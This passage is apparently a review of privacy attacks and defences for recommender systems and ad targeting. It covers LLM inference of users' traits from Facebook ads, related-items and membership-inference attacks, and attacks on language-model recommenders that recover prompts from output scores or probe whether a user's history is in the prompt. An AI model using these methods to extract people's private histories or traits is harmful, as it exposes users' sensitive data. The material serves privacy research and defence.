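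The cost saving is more convincing. Gemini 2.0 Flash processed 100 sessions in 138 seconds for about $0.18. A person needed about two hours, which would cost $40 at the assumed wage of $20 an hour. The model was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster, and processing all 63,864 sessions at that price would cost about $114. But this model was 14 percentage points worse than people at identifying gender, and the study does not give the costs of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well as people.

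Stronger models released since then might guess better from the same ads. But they can't recover information the ads don't contain, and the poor results for income may be due more to the ads than to the models.

### What the volunteers' ads can't settle

The volunteers chose to join a project about advertising. About three-quarters had a degree, 62% were men, and 35% preferred the Greens, so the accuracy figures might be higher or lower for other Australians. For example, most of the volunteers preferred either Labor or the Greens, and those two groups may be harder to tell apart than either is from Coalition voters. The plugin also worked only on desktop computers, so the results may not apply to people who use Facebook on their phones.

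The study does not show why the ads were informative. Chen and colleagues emphasise Facebook's software, which can deliver an ad mostly to one group even when the advertiser has not asked for this. But advertisers could also choose an audience by age and gender, the two details the model predicted best. The study also does not compare ads from before and after Meta removed sensitive targeting options in January 2022, so it cannot show whether the change made people's politics harder to infer.

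Chen and colleagues imagine the attacker as the maker of a browser extension, such as an ad blocker or a coupon finder, that secretly copies the ads its users see. An extension that can read Ruth's Facebook page could also read her name, her friends' posts and perhaps her messages, which might reveal more about her than the ads. The researchers argue that collecting ads would attract less suspicion than collecting her browsing history. They may be right, but they did not build such an extension or submit one for review.

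### Whether this was the first evidence

More than a decade before Chen and colleagues' study, Castelluccia and colleagues measured how much ads reveal about the people who receive them, and called their study the first to do so. Chen and colleagues do not cite it. They describe their own findings as the first empirical evidence that the ads a person receives form a detailed record of who she is, which is wrong as a general claim.

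The Facebook study used a far larger collection of ads, which real users had received, and checked its results against those users' own answers instead of an advertising company's profile. It also showed that an attacker could use an ordinary language model for work that had previously needed specialised software.

The Facebook study also fits the word "solely" better than the experiments on Amazon's lists or Facebook's advertising tools, because the observer knew nothing about each user beforehand, put nothing into the system, and saw only the ads. The 2012 eavesdropper came close but also used the pages on which the ads appeared. But the Facebook study can't be one of the breaches Wang and colleagues had in mind in 2022, because it came later. It also inferred broad facts such as age, with varying success, and did not try to find out whether a user had clicked on or bought a particular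 thing.

### Incidents reported by users and journalists

Users and journalists have also described cases in which ads or suggestions revealed private information about someone. These reports can show how people are harmed outside an experiment, but they rarely establish which data caused the ad or suggestion.

One of the earliest examples provides almost no evidence. In February 2008, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow published a post called "Outed by Amazon" on the blog Computational Complexity. It consists of one sentence, which calls the case "either the worst or the best example of a recommendation system in action", and a credit to the opera blog parterre box. The source is probably a post there by James Jorden, which included a screenshot that a reader had sent from his own Amazon account. The word "outed" suggests a joke about the reader's sexual orientation. Neither post describes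 an onlooker or any harm, and the reader had chosen to share the screenshot.

Two days later, Computational Complexity reported that Amazon had recommended a toaster to Fortnow's co-blogger after he bought a comedy CD by a group called Throwing Toasters. The people he consulted offered three explanations: the software had matched the words, one of the CD's few other buyers had also bought a toaster, or it was a bug. Anyone who saw only the recommendation would have wrongly guessed that he needed a toaster.

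**People You May Know**, the Facebook feature that suggests other users as friends, has led to more serious reports. *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (Splinter, 2016), by the journalist Kashmir Hill, describes the case of a psychiatrist in a small town. One of her patients, a snowboarder in his thirties, began to see suggestions for older and infirm people. He guessed that they were patients too, and when he showed the psychiatrist the list, she recognised some of them. Another patient learned the full name of someone she had met in the office's lift when Facebook suggested that person as a friend.

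The patients could make these inferences because of what they already knew about their own lives. The snowboarder knew that he saw a psychiatrist and that the people on his list were nothing like his friends, while a stranger looking at the same list would have seen only unfamiliar names. The case also shows that the suggestions a person receives can expose both that person and others.

The evidence comes from the psychiatrist, whom Hill did not name. She could not put Hill in touch with the patients because of medical confidentiality. Hill's theory was that the patients had the psychiatrist's number in their phones and had shared their contacts with Facebook, which then treated them as people with an acquaintance in common. *Giving Your Phone Number to Facebook Can Be a Bad Idea* (Roberts, 2016) reports that Facebook would neither confirm nor deny this. Roberts found it hard to think of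 another explanation, but nobody tested the theory.

Hill later reported similar experiences among sex workers in Gizmodo's *How Facebook Outs Sex Workers*. A woman she calls Leila used a different name, email address and phone number for her work and had given Facebook only her ordinary details, yet it suggested some of her regular clients as friends. Leila feared that Facebook was also suggesting her to them, which would have revealed her real name, but the article does not establish that it did.

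Ela Darling, who works in pornography and spoke under her professional name, described more direct harm. She said Facebook had recommended her private account to her fans, some of whom harassed her and tried to find her family. She deleted the account. She did not know how Facebook had connected her two identities.

Facebook told Gizmodo that the feature used more than 100 signals, none of them from other companies' apps or the phone's location services. It also said that a setting would keep a person out of other people's suggestions, then admitted the next day that it did not. After the article appeared, a spokesperson said, "We fell short here, and we will do better," but the company did not explain what had linked Leila to her clients.

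The best-known story of this kind involves the American retailer Target. In 2012, *The New York Times Magazine* reported that a father had complained to a Target shop near Minneapolis about the baby-goods coupons it was sending his teenage daughter, and later apologised because he had learned that she was pregnant. Target did have a statistical model that estimated from a customer's purchases whether she was pregnant, but the story about the father comes from an employee whom the magazine did not name.

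If the story is true, the father was an onlooker who saw his daughter's coupons and at first wrongly took them for a mistake. The coupons reflected a prediction about her, not a record that she was pregnant. A father whose daughter was not pregnant might have complained about the same coupons, but his story would not have become famous, so this one case doesn't show how often such coupons are right.

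## Simulated attacks in which the right answers are known

Nobody outside Amazon could check the 2011 inferences about its customers, because only the company had the purchase records. Researchers can avoid this problem by building their own recommender from a published dataset of ratings or purchases. They hide part of the data from a simulated attacker, provide the recommender's output, and count how many of the attacker's inferences match the hidden data. They can also test the attack on thousands of people at once, whereas the LibraryThing experiment had three.

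In a simulation, the researchers also decide how many people use the service, how often its lists change and what else the attacker can see. Any of these choices can make an attack look easier or harder than it would be on a real site.

### The Netflix simulation

The dataset that Netflix published for its contest contains about 100 million dated ratings of 17,770 films by 460,000 users. Calandrino and colleagues used it to build a recommender much like Amazon's original one, which compared items by cosine similarity. They ignored the star ratings and recorded only whether a user had rated each film, so a correct inference would show that a user had rated a film, but not that they liked it.

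They drew a random sample of 10,000 users, who had made about two million ratings, and let the attacker see a random half of each user's ratings. Every film had a public list of the 50 most similar films, with exact similarity scores, and the lists changed daily. The attacker tried to infer further ratings from July 2005. He concentrated on the 1,570 or so users with at least 100 public ratings, about 16% of the sample, who made roughly 1,510 ratings that month. The results are averages over ten random samples:

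| Inferences made | Correct inferences | Share of the month's ratings found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 22% (about 330) | 22% |
| 141 | 80% (about 113) | 7.5% |
| About 75 | 90% (about 68) | 4.5% |

At 90% accuracy, the attacker missed more than 95% of the ratings and learned something true about at most 68 people, or one in 23 of those he targeted.

The researchers also checked where an ordinary predictor would have ranked the films that the attack correctly inferred. The median rank was outside the top 1,000, so guessing the predictor's top 1,000 films for every user would have missed at least half of what the attack found. This is good evidence that the changes in the lists revealed what individuals had done. Ratings of obscure films were the easiest to infer.

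The researchers assumed that the attacker always knew how many films each user had rated in total, which probably helped him more than it seems to. They used this number to exclude days on which a user rated more than five films, because guessing popular films is too likely to succeed when someone rates a hundred in a day. But the number would also tell a real attacker on which days his target had rated anything at all, and few shops publish that.

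Calandrino and colleagues did not expect accurate results on the full dataset of 460,000 users. Films there had about 5,600 ratings on average, compared with about 110 in the sample, so one more rating would change a film's similarity scores far less. Most pairs of films, weighted by popularity, also received dozens of simultaneous ratings on any one day, so the attacker could not easily tell whose rating had changed a list.

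The number of users per item matters more here than the number of users alone. The sample had about one user for every two films, while the full dataset had 26 users for every film. Amazon has far more customers than the Netflix dataset had users, but it also has millions of products, so the 4.5% does not estimate what an attacker could learn there.

### Fake accounts

The fake-account attack on user-based filtering works only if Ruth is among the nearest neighbours of the accounts that copy her known items. Calandrino and colleagues estimate that about eight known items are enough, but the number depends on how rarely two people share many items. If one user in five has each item, independently of the others, about one user in 390,000 has all eight. With ten times as many users, the attacker would need only one or two more items, because the number he needs grows with the logarithm of the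 number of users. If the service lets people change old ratings, he can also reuse the same fake accounts for his next target.

Ruth will not always be among the nearest neighbours, because a long history lowers her cosine similarity to the fake accounts. If she has 200 items, including the eight known ones, her similarity to a fake account is 8/√(8 × 200), or 0.2. A stranger with only 20 items, four of them among the eight, scores 4/√(8 × 20), or about 0.32. The fake accounts would then receive the stranger's items, and the attacker would wrongly attribute them to Ruth. He can reduce this risk by using the most obscure items he knows about.

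Calandrino and colleagues described the attack but did not test it. Frey, Guerraoui and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack*, ran such an attack on real data and found it effective, but concluded that similarity between real users may protect at least some of them. A follow-up, *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack: Similarity Metrics do Matter!* (2018), compared similarity measures and described a new one that gives good recommendations while making the attacker's guesses less accurate.

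### Membership inference from a list of recommendations

The attacks on Netflix ratings and nearest neighbours aim to find particular items, while membership inference only tests whether the system used a person's data at all. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) were the first to try this on recommenders. Their attacker knows Ruth's history and sees the ordered list of items the system recommends to her, but not the probabilities behind it.

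He first uses a separate set of ratings to describe each item as a short list of numbers. He then averages the numbers for the items in Ruth's history, does the same for her recommendations, and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose two numbers describe each film, one for horror and one for romance. Ruth's history averages (0.8, 0.1). If the system has used her data, her recommendations might average (0.7, 0.2), a difference of (0.1, −0.1). If it has not, she gets the most popular films, which might average (0.3, 0.5), a difference of (0.5, −0.4).

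To learn which differences indicate a member, the attacker needs examples with known answers. He builds an imitation recommender from his own data, so he knows whose records it used, and trains a small neural network on the differences it produces. He then uses the network to infer whether Ruth is a member.

The researchers tested the attack on ratings from Last.fm, MovieLens and Amazon's digital music shop. The table gives the attack's AUC (guessing would score 0.5) when the attacker knew the recommender's algorithm and had data of the same kind. The latent factor model describes users and items by short lists of numbers, and neural collaborative filtering adds a neural network. The last column shows the effect of a defence.

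| Recommender | Last.fm | MovieLens | Amazon music | Amazon music, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based filtering | 0.939 | 0.998 | 0.926 | 0.812 |
| Latent factor model | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.775 | 0.513 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.916 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.576 |

The attack was much less reliable when the attacker knew less. If he had the right kind of data but imitated the wrong algorithm, the AUC ranged from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.98. When he had neither the right data nor the right algorithm, Zhang and colleagues give examples ranging from 0.55 to 0.75. He also needed a long list. In one test on MovieLens, reducing the list from 100 films to 20 lowered the AUC from 0.998 to 0.764. An onlooker who saw only one row of suggestions would have even less information.

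**Popularity Randomization**, the defence in the last column, gives each non-member a random tenth of a larger set of popular items, instead of showing all of them the same 100 most popular items. Non-members then look less alike. The defence made recommendations only slightly less accurate. With item-based filtering on MovieLens, for example, the hit rate, which measures how often the recommender's suggestions include an item the user really chose, fell by 2%. But the defence doesn't change members' recommendations, so anyone who sees Ruth's list can still infer her tastes from it.

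### What membership reveals

An attacker who finds out that Ruth is a member does not learn a new preference, because he needed her history to carry out the attack. Membership can still be sensitive in itself. *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender for treatment plans, whose members are probably patients. But an attacker who already has Ruth's treatment history hardly needs the attack to learn that she is a patient.

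The attack makes more sense when the attacker gets the history from somewhere else. An attacker might know which films Ruth rated on one site and want to find out whether another company has obtained the data. Ruth could run the same test herself, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people could use membership inference to check whether a recommender is using their data.

### When non-members get the bestseller list

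In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the system treated every non-member as a new user and showed them popular items. The attack therefore only had to distinguish a personal list from a list of popular items. Chi and colleagues used this difference without an imitation recommender. Their attacker opens an empty account to see what the system shows newcomers, then infers that Ruth is a member if her recommendations are closer to her own history than to that list.

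The attacker needs Ruth's history, her recommendations and a set of ratings to calculate the items' numbers, but not the algorithm or its training data. He and colleagues warn in their survey that errors in these numbers can make similarity an unreliable sign of membership. Chi and colleagues' tests included three sequential recommenders, BERT4Rec, Caser and GRU4Rec, which use the order of a person's past choices to suggest the next one. The table shows how often the attacker was right, compared with about 50% for guessing. Ta-feng is a grocery dataset.

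| Recommender | MovieLens | Amazon beauty products | Ta-feng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based filtering | 79.3% | 81.5% | 98.1% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 96.8% | 62.0% | 85.6% |
| BERT4Rec | 80.8% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| Caser | 98.6% | 72.7% | 97.7% |
| GRU4Rec | 98.3% | 92.3% | 99.1% |

The attacker mistook 2.5% to 5.9% of non-members for members on MovieLens and none on the other two datasets. These low rates are largely due to the design of the experiment, because the rule can never classify a non-member as a member if she gets exactly the same list as the empty account. He missed members more often. With neural collaborative filtering on the beauty products, for example, he identified only 24% of the members.

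When Chi and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' attack without knowing the algorithm or the training data, it was right between 40% and 67% of the time on MovieLens. The new attack was also faster, averaging about 4 seconds instead of 129. Chi and colleagues proposed differential privacy and random recommendations for non-members as defences, but did not test them.

A real non-member may have a long history that the company did not use, for instance because she opted out. In *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems*, Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research for ignoring such people. They studied hybrid recommenders, which combine a person's history with details such as her age, gender, occupation and postcode. These systems personalise suggestions even for newcomers, so an empty account no longer shows the attacker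 what non-members see.

He solves this by asking the system for two lists. For the first, he supplies Ruth's history and personal details, and for the second, only her details. If the first list is closer to her history than to the second list, he infers that she is a member. This worked for 75% to 93% of users in tests with two hybrid recommenders and two MovieLens datasets, while two older attacks worked for 49% to 55%. But the attacker has to know Ruth's details as well as her history. The system also has to accept both from him, and an ordinary shop does not let a visitor get recommendations by submitting another customer's history.

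Chi and colleagues also tested differential privacy by adding random noise to members' histories. For one recommender on the smaller MovieLens dataset, the attack's accuracy was 91% without noise, 80% with an ε of 1, 78% with an ε of 0.5, and 51% with an ε of 0.1. If half the people tested were members, a guarantee covering everything the attacker saw would limit accuracy to about 73% when ε is 1 and 62% when ε is 0.5, apart from a tiny allowance for δ. The measured accuracies of 80% and 78% exceed these limits, so the noise seems to have protected people less than the stated values of ε imply. The study does not report how much worse the noise made the recommendations.

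### Recovering the prompt of a language model

A language model can act as a recommender if software writes the user's age, gender and past choices into a prompt and asks a question such as whether the user would like a certain film. The model calculates a score for every word that could come next. These scores depend on the whole prompt, so an attacker who obtains them may be able to recover its contents. This is called an inversion attack, and unlike membership inference, it can reveal items that the attacker did not know about.

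Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, trained a second language model to reconstruct prompts from the scores. They created 1.5 million artificial prompts about films and another 1.5 million about books, using public ratings from datasets other than the ones they attacked. During an attack, the second model generates several possible prompts. The attacker runs each one through the recommender and keeps the one whose scores best match those he originally obtained.

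The simulated attacks used two recommenders. TallRec describes a user's history entirely in words, while CoLLM also uses patterns from other users' behaviour. An inference about personal details counted as correct only if both age and gender were right.

| Recommender and subject | Titles recovered | Age and gender both correct |
|---|---|---|
| TallRec, films | 65% | 87% |
| TallRec, books | 35% | 83% |
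| CoLLM, films | 51% | 50% |
| CoLLM, books | 26% | 28% |

For comparison, models trained on general prompts recovered fewer than 0.5% of the titles and never got both personal details right. This shows that the attacker needs suitable training data, but it is a weak baseline because it doesn't show how much better the attack does than naming popular films and guessing the most common age and gender.

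The model recovered titles more easily if they had also appeared in the training prompts, as 96% of the film titles in the test had, compared with 83% of the book titles. Book titles were also longer, and the model almost never recovered the longest ones. Results got worse by about 20% to 24% as prompts went from three titles to eleven, so a prompt listing several years of purchases might be much harder to reconstruct.

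The researchers also made TallRec worse on purpose by adding random prompts to its training data. Its AUC for predicting what people would like fell from 0.66 to 0.59, but the attacker still recovered 63% of the film titles. A recommender can therefore reveal what a person has watched even when it is bad at predicting what they will enjoy.

An onlooker or another customer would not normally see the scores, and the visible answer may be just "yes" or "no". Wang, Tang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could easily intercept the scores as they travel from the language model to the rest of the system. Encrypting the connection would make this much harder. The attacker also has to send the recommender many prompts of his own and read their scores. The study did not test any defences.

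### Customers whose records appear in the prompt

Some developers adapt a language model by putting a few customers' histories into its prompt as examples, which is cheaper than retraining the model. These examples may influence what it recommends to other people. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker who knows a customer's history can find out if it is one of the examples. The attacker sees only the text the model writes, not its scores.

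The simplest method is to ask the model whether it has seen a given user. In an early version of the study, Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, answered correctly more than 99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another method is to send the model an altered version of Ruth's history. If her real history is already in the prompt, the altered one should change the recommendations less than it otherwise would. With the older Llama 2 7B, this second method worked more than 85% of the time for films and 90% for music.

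The revised version tested Llama 4, Mistral and GPT-OSS 120B. The altered-history method again worked well, as did counting how many of Ruth's known items the model repeated. Llama 4 and GPT-OSS were more vulnerable than older models. Comparing the recommendations with Ruth's history, as Zhang and colleagues had done, worked poorly. The researchers had to judge similarity from the titles' wording, and members and non-members looked much the same.

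Because MovieLens is widely available, He, Gu and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned the histories before the experiment. They showed each model all but one of a user's films and asked for the missing one. The models were right at most 0.22% of the time, so the attacks were almost certainly detecting what was in the prompt.

As with other membership inference, the attacker mainly learns from a correct answer that the service used Ruth's record. But a model that repeats items from its examples might also reveal purchases to somebody who knows only part of her history. The experiments did not measure this, because the attacker already had the history he was looking for.

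The researchers tried two defences. Adding protective instructions to the prompt almost completely stopped the attacker from getting an answer by asking directly, but it was much less effective against the altered-history and repetition methods. Filtering the model's output helped in some tests, especially with beauty products, but not reliably. They suggest differentially private prompts as a more principled solution, but expect them to make the recommendations less useful.

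## Defences that restrict what the system shows

A site can reduce leaks by showing observers less information or by delaying it. Calandrino and colleagues proposed five such restrictions for related-items lists in their 2011 study. They did not test any of them, and none guarantees a limit on what an observer can infer, but they expected a careful combination to bring substantial benefits with only modest drawbacks. Facebook's minimum audience size is a similar restriction on advertisers.

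### Why the bottom of a list and rare items leak most

Suppose 25 customers, including Ruth, own a guide to mosses. The shop ranks other products by cosine similarity and shows the top six on the guide's page. Each row of the table shows what would happen if Ruth bought that row's product next and nobody else bought anything.

| Position | Product | Buyers | Buyers who own the moss guide | Similarity | Similarity after Ruth buys it | New position |
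|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fern guide | 36 | 15 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 1 |
| 2 | Lichen guide | 49 | 14 | 0.400 | 0.424 | 2 |
| 3 | Hand lens | 100 | 15 | 0.300 | 0.318 | 3 |
| 4 | Road atlas | 400 | 18 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 4 |
| 5 | Bird guide | 625 | 21 | 0.168 | 0.176 | 5 |
| 6 | Bankruptcy guide | 16 | 3 | 0.150 | 0.194 | 4 |
| Not shown | Pamphlet on debt | 4 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.179 | 5 |

Scores near the top are at least 0.1 apart, so one purchase cannot change the order there, but scores near the bottom are less than 0.02 apart. Few other people have bought the bankruptcy guide or the pamphlet, so Ruth's purchase adds 0.04 to the guide's score and 0.08 to the pamphlet's, but only 0.01 to the road atlas's.

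### The five restrictions

If the shop shortened the list to three products, none of these purchases would change it, but customers would lose the less obvious suggestions further down. An observer could respond by watching the pages of Ruth's rarest books, where even the top of the list changes easily. If a book has only four buyers, two of them buying the same other product may be enough to put that product first. The algorithm in the Amazon experiment already used only the top ten related items.

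Updating rare items less often makes it harder to connect a change with one purchase. Calandrino and colleagues suggest updating them only a few times a year. If the bankruptcy guide sells once a week, a daily update usually reflects one buyer at most, while a quarterly update combines about 13. But the other 12 buyers hide Ruth's purchase only if they own some of the same books. If they don't, the guide still rises in the lists for all her known books, and the observer only has to wait longer to see it. If a pamphlet sells only twice a year, each sale may be the only one in its batch. The shop would also have to delay sales ranks, since they could reveal the date of a purchase. Customers would see outdated lists when an obscure book suddenly became popular.

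Slow updates may have contributed to the weak results on Last.fm's monthly lists, but so may the site's tendency to leave out unpopular tracks.

Cross-genre links put "straddlers", people with interests in several unrelated genres, at particular risk. Few people buy books on both mosses and bankruptcy, so a change that links the two subjects points to a small group. A shop could leave out such links unless the relationship is strong, but customers would then miss some surprising and useful suggestions. An observer who knew that Ruth owned other finance books could still watch the lists for those books. A high similarity score is also a risky test of a strong relationship, because two books whose only buyer is the same person have a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible score. Requiring a minimum number of shared buyers would be safer.

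Limits on automated access reduce the number of people an attacker can watch. Hunch allowed each developer key 5,000 requests a day, and the experiment on Hunch needed between 500 and 2,500 per target, so one key was enough for two to ten people. An attacker could easily get more keys. Stricter limits would also obstruct legitimate uses, such as research on what shops recommend. They would do little against an attacker who targets only Ruth and needs about a hundred pages a day.

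An opt-out can prevent the leak, but only if it also keeps the purchase from affecting other people's recommendations. In 2011, Amazon let customers exclude a purchase, such as a gift, from their own recommendations. Calandrino and colleagues proposed letting customers stop a purchase from influencing the system at all. The related-items lists would then reveal nothing about it, however long an observer watched, but the shop would also have to leave it out of the sales rank. If many customers opted out, recommendations could get much worse for everyone.

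If Ruth excludes the bankruptcy guide a week after buying it, the guide's similarity to the moss guide falls from 0.194 back to 0.150, and it drops from fourth place to sixth. The 2011 attack ignored removals, but an observer could detect the exclusion by looking for items that fall in several of her lists at once. To prevent this, the shop would need to let her exclude a purchase before it enters the lists.

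Each of the five restrictions interferes with a known attack, and a different attack might get around it. When a reader suggested adding noise, Calandrino warned that without a guarantee, somebody might find a clever new attack that still worked.

### A limit on the attacker's confidence

Chen, Xie and Lakshmanan (2014), in *Thwarting passive privacy attacks in collaborative filtering*, tried to provide a privacy guarantee for related-items lists. They overstate the evidence for the threat by crediting the 2011 attack with over 90% accuracy on Amazon, where nobody could measure it, but their defence does not depend on that figure.

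The **δ-bound** condition limits what an attacker who knows some of a user's items can infer by comparing two versions of the lists. For any item that has entered a list or moved up, the probability that the user has it must be no more than δ. The site checks this by calculating what share of the people who have all the known items also have the new one. The condition can fail even when many people have the known items. If ten people have them all and all ten also have the new item, the attacker can be certain about each of them.

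The study gives an example with eight users. An attacker knows that Alice has rated items A, B, C and D, and wants to know whether she has rated a sensitive item, X. After an update, X has entered the lists for A, C and D and has risen from third to first in the list for B. The ratings in the example give these probabilities:

| Items the attacker uses | People who rated them | Of these, people who rated X | Probability |
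|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| B | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| D | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| A and D | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| B and D | 3 | 2 | 67% |

Suppose the site sets δ at 0.8. Two rows exceed the limit: C alone, and A and B together. The site needs to remove X only from the list for C and from the list for either A or B. Every combination that still shows a change is then within the limit. Chen, Xie and Lakshmanan call this **suppression**. The site fills each gap with another item whose appearance does not break the limit.

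The second method, **permutation**, moves a rising item back down where possible. Here the site would return X to third place in the list for B, remove it from the list for C, and leave the lists for A and D unchanged. Customers lose one entry instead of two. With δ at 0.1, the setting used in most of the tests, X could not enter or rise in any of the four lists.

Finding the smallest set of changes is computationally hard when there are many items, so at each step the algorithm changes the list whose change resolves the most remaining problems. It also compares each new set of lists with several earlier ones, because an attacker may have saved them. The default "attack window" covers four sets, including the new one.

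Chen, Xie and Lakshmanan tested both methods on two collections of film ratings. MovieLens had 1 million ratings by 6,000 users, and Flixster had 8.4 million by 1 million users. The first lists were based on about 10% of the ratings, and each update added another 5% by default. Most tests used lists of five films.

The highest probability for any user stayed below δ in every test. This mainly confirms that the program worked, since it is designed to remove or move any entry that would break the limit. An older approach, adding random noise to the ratings, left the probability at 100% for some users. The new methods left most lists unchanged, and the altered lists kept most of their films. The study graphs these losses but doesn't give percentages. Permutation removed fewer films than suppression and was usually at least twice as fast.

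Lists based on joint purchases might lose more, because they are designed to show products that many owners of the first product also have. If Ruth bought the bankruptcy guide, 4 of the 25 owners of the moss guide (16%) would have it, so with δ at 0.1 the shop would keep it in sixth place. But 60% of the moss guide's owners also have the fern guide, so the shop would have to hold the fern guide back too whenever it rose, although the connection is obvious and harmless.

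The guarantee also depends on what the attacker knows. The calculation treats everyone with the known items as equally likely to have the new one. An attacker who knows that most of the other matching customers have never bought a book about debt can rule them out and become much more confident that Ruth has. δ also does not limit how much the attacker learns. If one customer in a thousand owns a book, a δ of 0.1 allows the attacker's estimate for Ruth to rise a hundredfold.

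An observer could also keep lists for longer than the attack window. Chen, Xie and Lakshmanan consider attacks lasting many months unrealistic, but saving a few hundred web pages takes almost no effort. Their condition covers only items that enter or rise in a list, so it does not guarantee protection against someone who knows the defence and looks for signs that the site has removed something.

### Encryption, on-device storage and federated training

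Many privacy methods are instead designed for users who may not trust the company running the recommender. *Federated Conversational Recommender System* (2025) distinguishes research on these methods from work on attackers who use the published recommendations or the trained model.

**Homomorphic encryption** lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. Ruth's device could send an encrypted 1 for each book she owns and an encrypted 0 for each book she does not. The server could add up everyone's values without reading any of them, and only the totals would be decrypted. If the calculation is correct, the totals and the related-items lists are the same as they would have been without encryption, so Ruth's purchase still moves the bankruptcy guide from sixth place to fourth.

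In their survey of defences, Jeckmans and colleagues mark randomisation as the only technique that helps against leaks through recommendations. Encrypted protocols do not help, with or without a central server, and some make more information public than an ordinary shop does. In one design in the survey, users jointly calculate a model of everybody's tastes under encryption, then publish the model so that each person can work out her own recommendations.

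In **federated training**, each user's device keeps the user's history, trains a copy of the recommender on it and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them with other people's. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that these changes can still reveal to the server which items a user has used, because a device usually changes the recommender's numbers only for those items. Large changes may also reveal high or low ratings. To hide this, devices can add changes for items the user hasn't used, but this may make the recommendations worse.

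However, the uploads may reveal little. *FedCRF* (2026) tested an attacker who intercepted the numbers describing each item and guessed that items with similar numbers belonged to the same user. The attacker recovered few real choices on any dataset. But this tested what devices send to the server, not what the finished system shows people.

Storing data on the device does protect it from other customers if it never affects what they see. *Preserving Privacy and Utility in LLM-Based Product Recommendations* (2025) describes a system that withholds sensitive purchases from the recommendation server. In one version, a language model chose which purchases to withhold, and a measure of how often ten suggestions included the right category fell only from 0.63 to 0.60. A small model on the device can then use the withheld purchases to make further suggestions. As with a complete opt-out, those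 purchases don't affect strangers' recommendations, but anyone looking at Ruth's screen can see suggestions based on the purchases she withheld.

Google's Protected Audience stored a person's interests in their browser and ran the ad auction there. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) describes the system and lists it as deprecated. Such a design can keep the interests from outside companies, but the winning ad still reflects them. Someone who sees the ads could use them to guess personal details about the person, as Chen, Tag and colleagues did with Facebook ads.

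Advertisers can also learn about their audience from how their ads perform. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) proves that any advertising system that is even minimally useful to advertisers must reveal something about its audience. In the paper's example, a company sells meal kits with two ads, one of which shows a toddler. If that ad does better, the audience probably includes many parents of young children. The company learns this from each ad's total results, wherever the targeting takes place.

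The proof concerns groups, but a group can be small and its members known to the advertiser. Hogan and colleagues imagine an advertiser discovering that a science-fiction book club has an unusually high rate of cancer. If the advertiser supplied the membership list, he knows which people the discovery is about.

### False clicks

Users can try to protect themselves by giving the system misleading data. AdNauseam, the browser tool that Howe and Nissenbaum describe in *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, does this by clicking on ads on the user's behalf. *HARPO* (2021) criticises the method because it chooses ads at random, without considering how the advertising company builds its profiles, and because the company may be able to detect it.

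Random clicks can leave a strong interest easy to see. Suppose Ruth clicks on 20 ads about debt, and a tool adds 200 clicks spread evenly over 100 subjects. Debt then has 22 clicks and every other subject has two. To hide her interest in debt, the tool would have to click about as often on ads about a few other subjects, and Ruth would then get suggestions about those too.

*Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2017) tested whether different patterns of clicking on ads could disguise a sensitive search. Clicking only on irrelevant ads worked best, but it didn't hide what the search was about, and no pattern helped consistently. The study concluded that ad clicks were not a practical defence.

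Advertising companies also have a reason to discard false clicks, because advertisers don't want to pay for them. In *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic* (2025), Google's Per Bjorke writes that the company uses large language models to find ad activity that does not come from a real person with genuine interest. He does not report testing the models against tools such as AdNauseam.

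Even if Ruth hides her preferences from the company, someone who can see her screen may still be able to infer them. *A Utility-Preserving Obfuscation Approach for YouTube Recommendations* (2022) proposes a tool that adds fake videos to a user's viewing history to mislead YouTube, then removes the unwanted suggestions they cause so that the user sees videos she likes. The better this filter works, the more the remaining suggestions reveal to an onlooker.

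### Opting out of personalised ads

An effective opt-out from personalised ads should reduce what an onlooker can infer about a person, because the ads no longer depend on her history. Her purchases still affect public lists unless the opt-out covers those as well.

Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* tested opt-outs made through Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells sites not to sell or share a visitor's data for targeted advertising. Four testers used new browser accounts that appeared to be in California or Colorado, where many companies must obey the signal. They visited 40 large retailers' sites, putting products in their baskets where possible, then visited ten news and entertainment sites three times over a week.

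Twelve retailers appeared to show the testers ads based on those visits. The researchers were almost certain about nine, because the ads pictured the exact products or came with an explanation that mentioned the tester's activity. One tester saw two related brands advertise the bra in her basket, so an onlooker would have learned which product she had considered.

The other 28 retailers did not necessarily obey the signal, since some may not have been advertising at the time. The testers also used a service that disguised their location, so a retailer that noticed might have decided the law did not apply. Several companies said they honoured the signal. Pottery Barn argued that the signal did not cover the kind of advertising the testers had seen.

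Later studies measured tracking instead of the ads themselves. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) found that 57–64% of publishers loaded fewer tracking pixels after an opt-out, but only 5–7% stopped loading them entirely. 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that an audit by the privacy company webXray found that 55% of the sites it checked in California set advertising cookies despite an opt-out. Google said the audit misunderstood its products, according to The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*. A tracking pixel or cookie does not prove that a later ad will reveal anything, so these figures are weaker evidence of what onlookers could learn than the pictures of products from testers' baskets.

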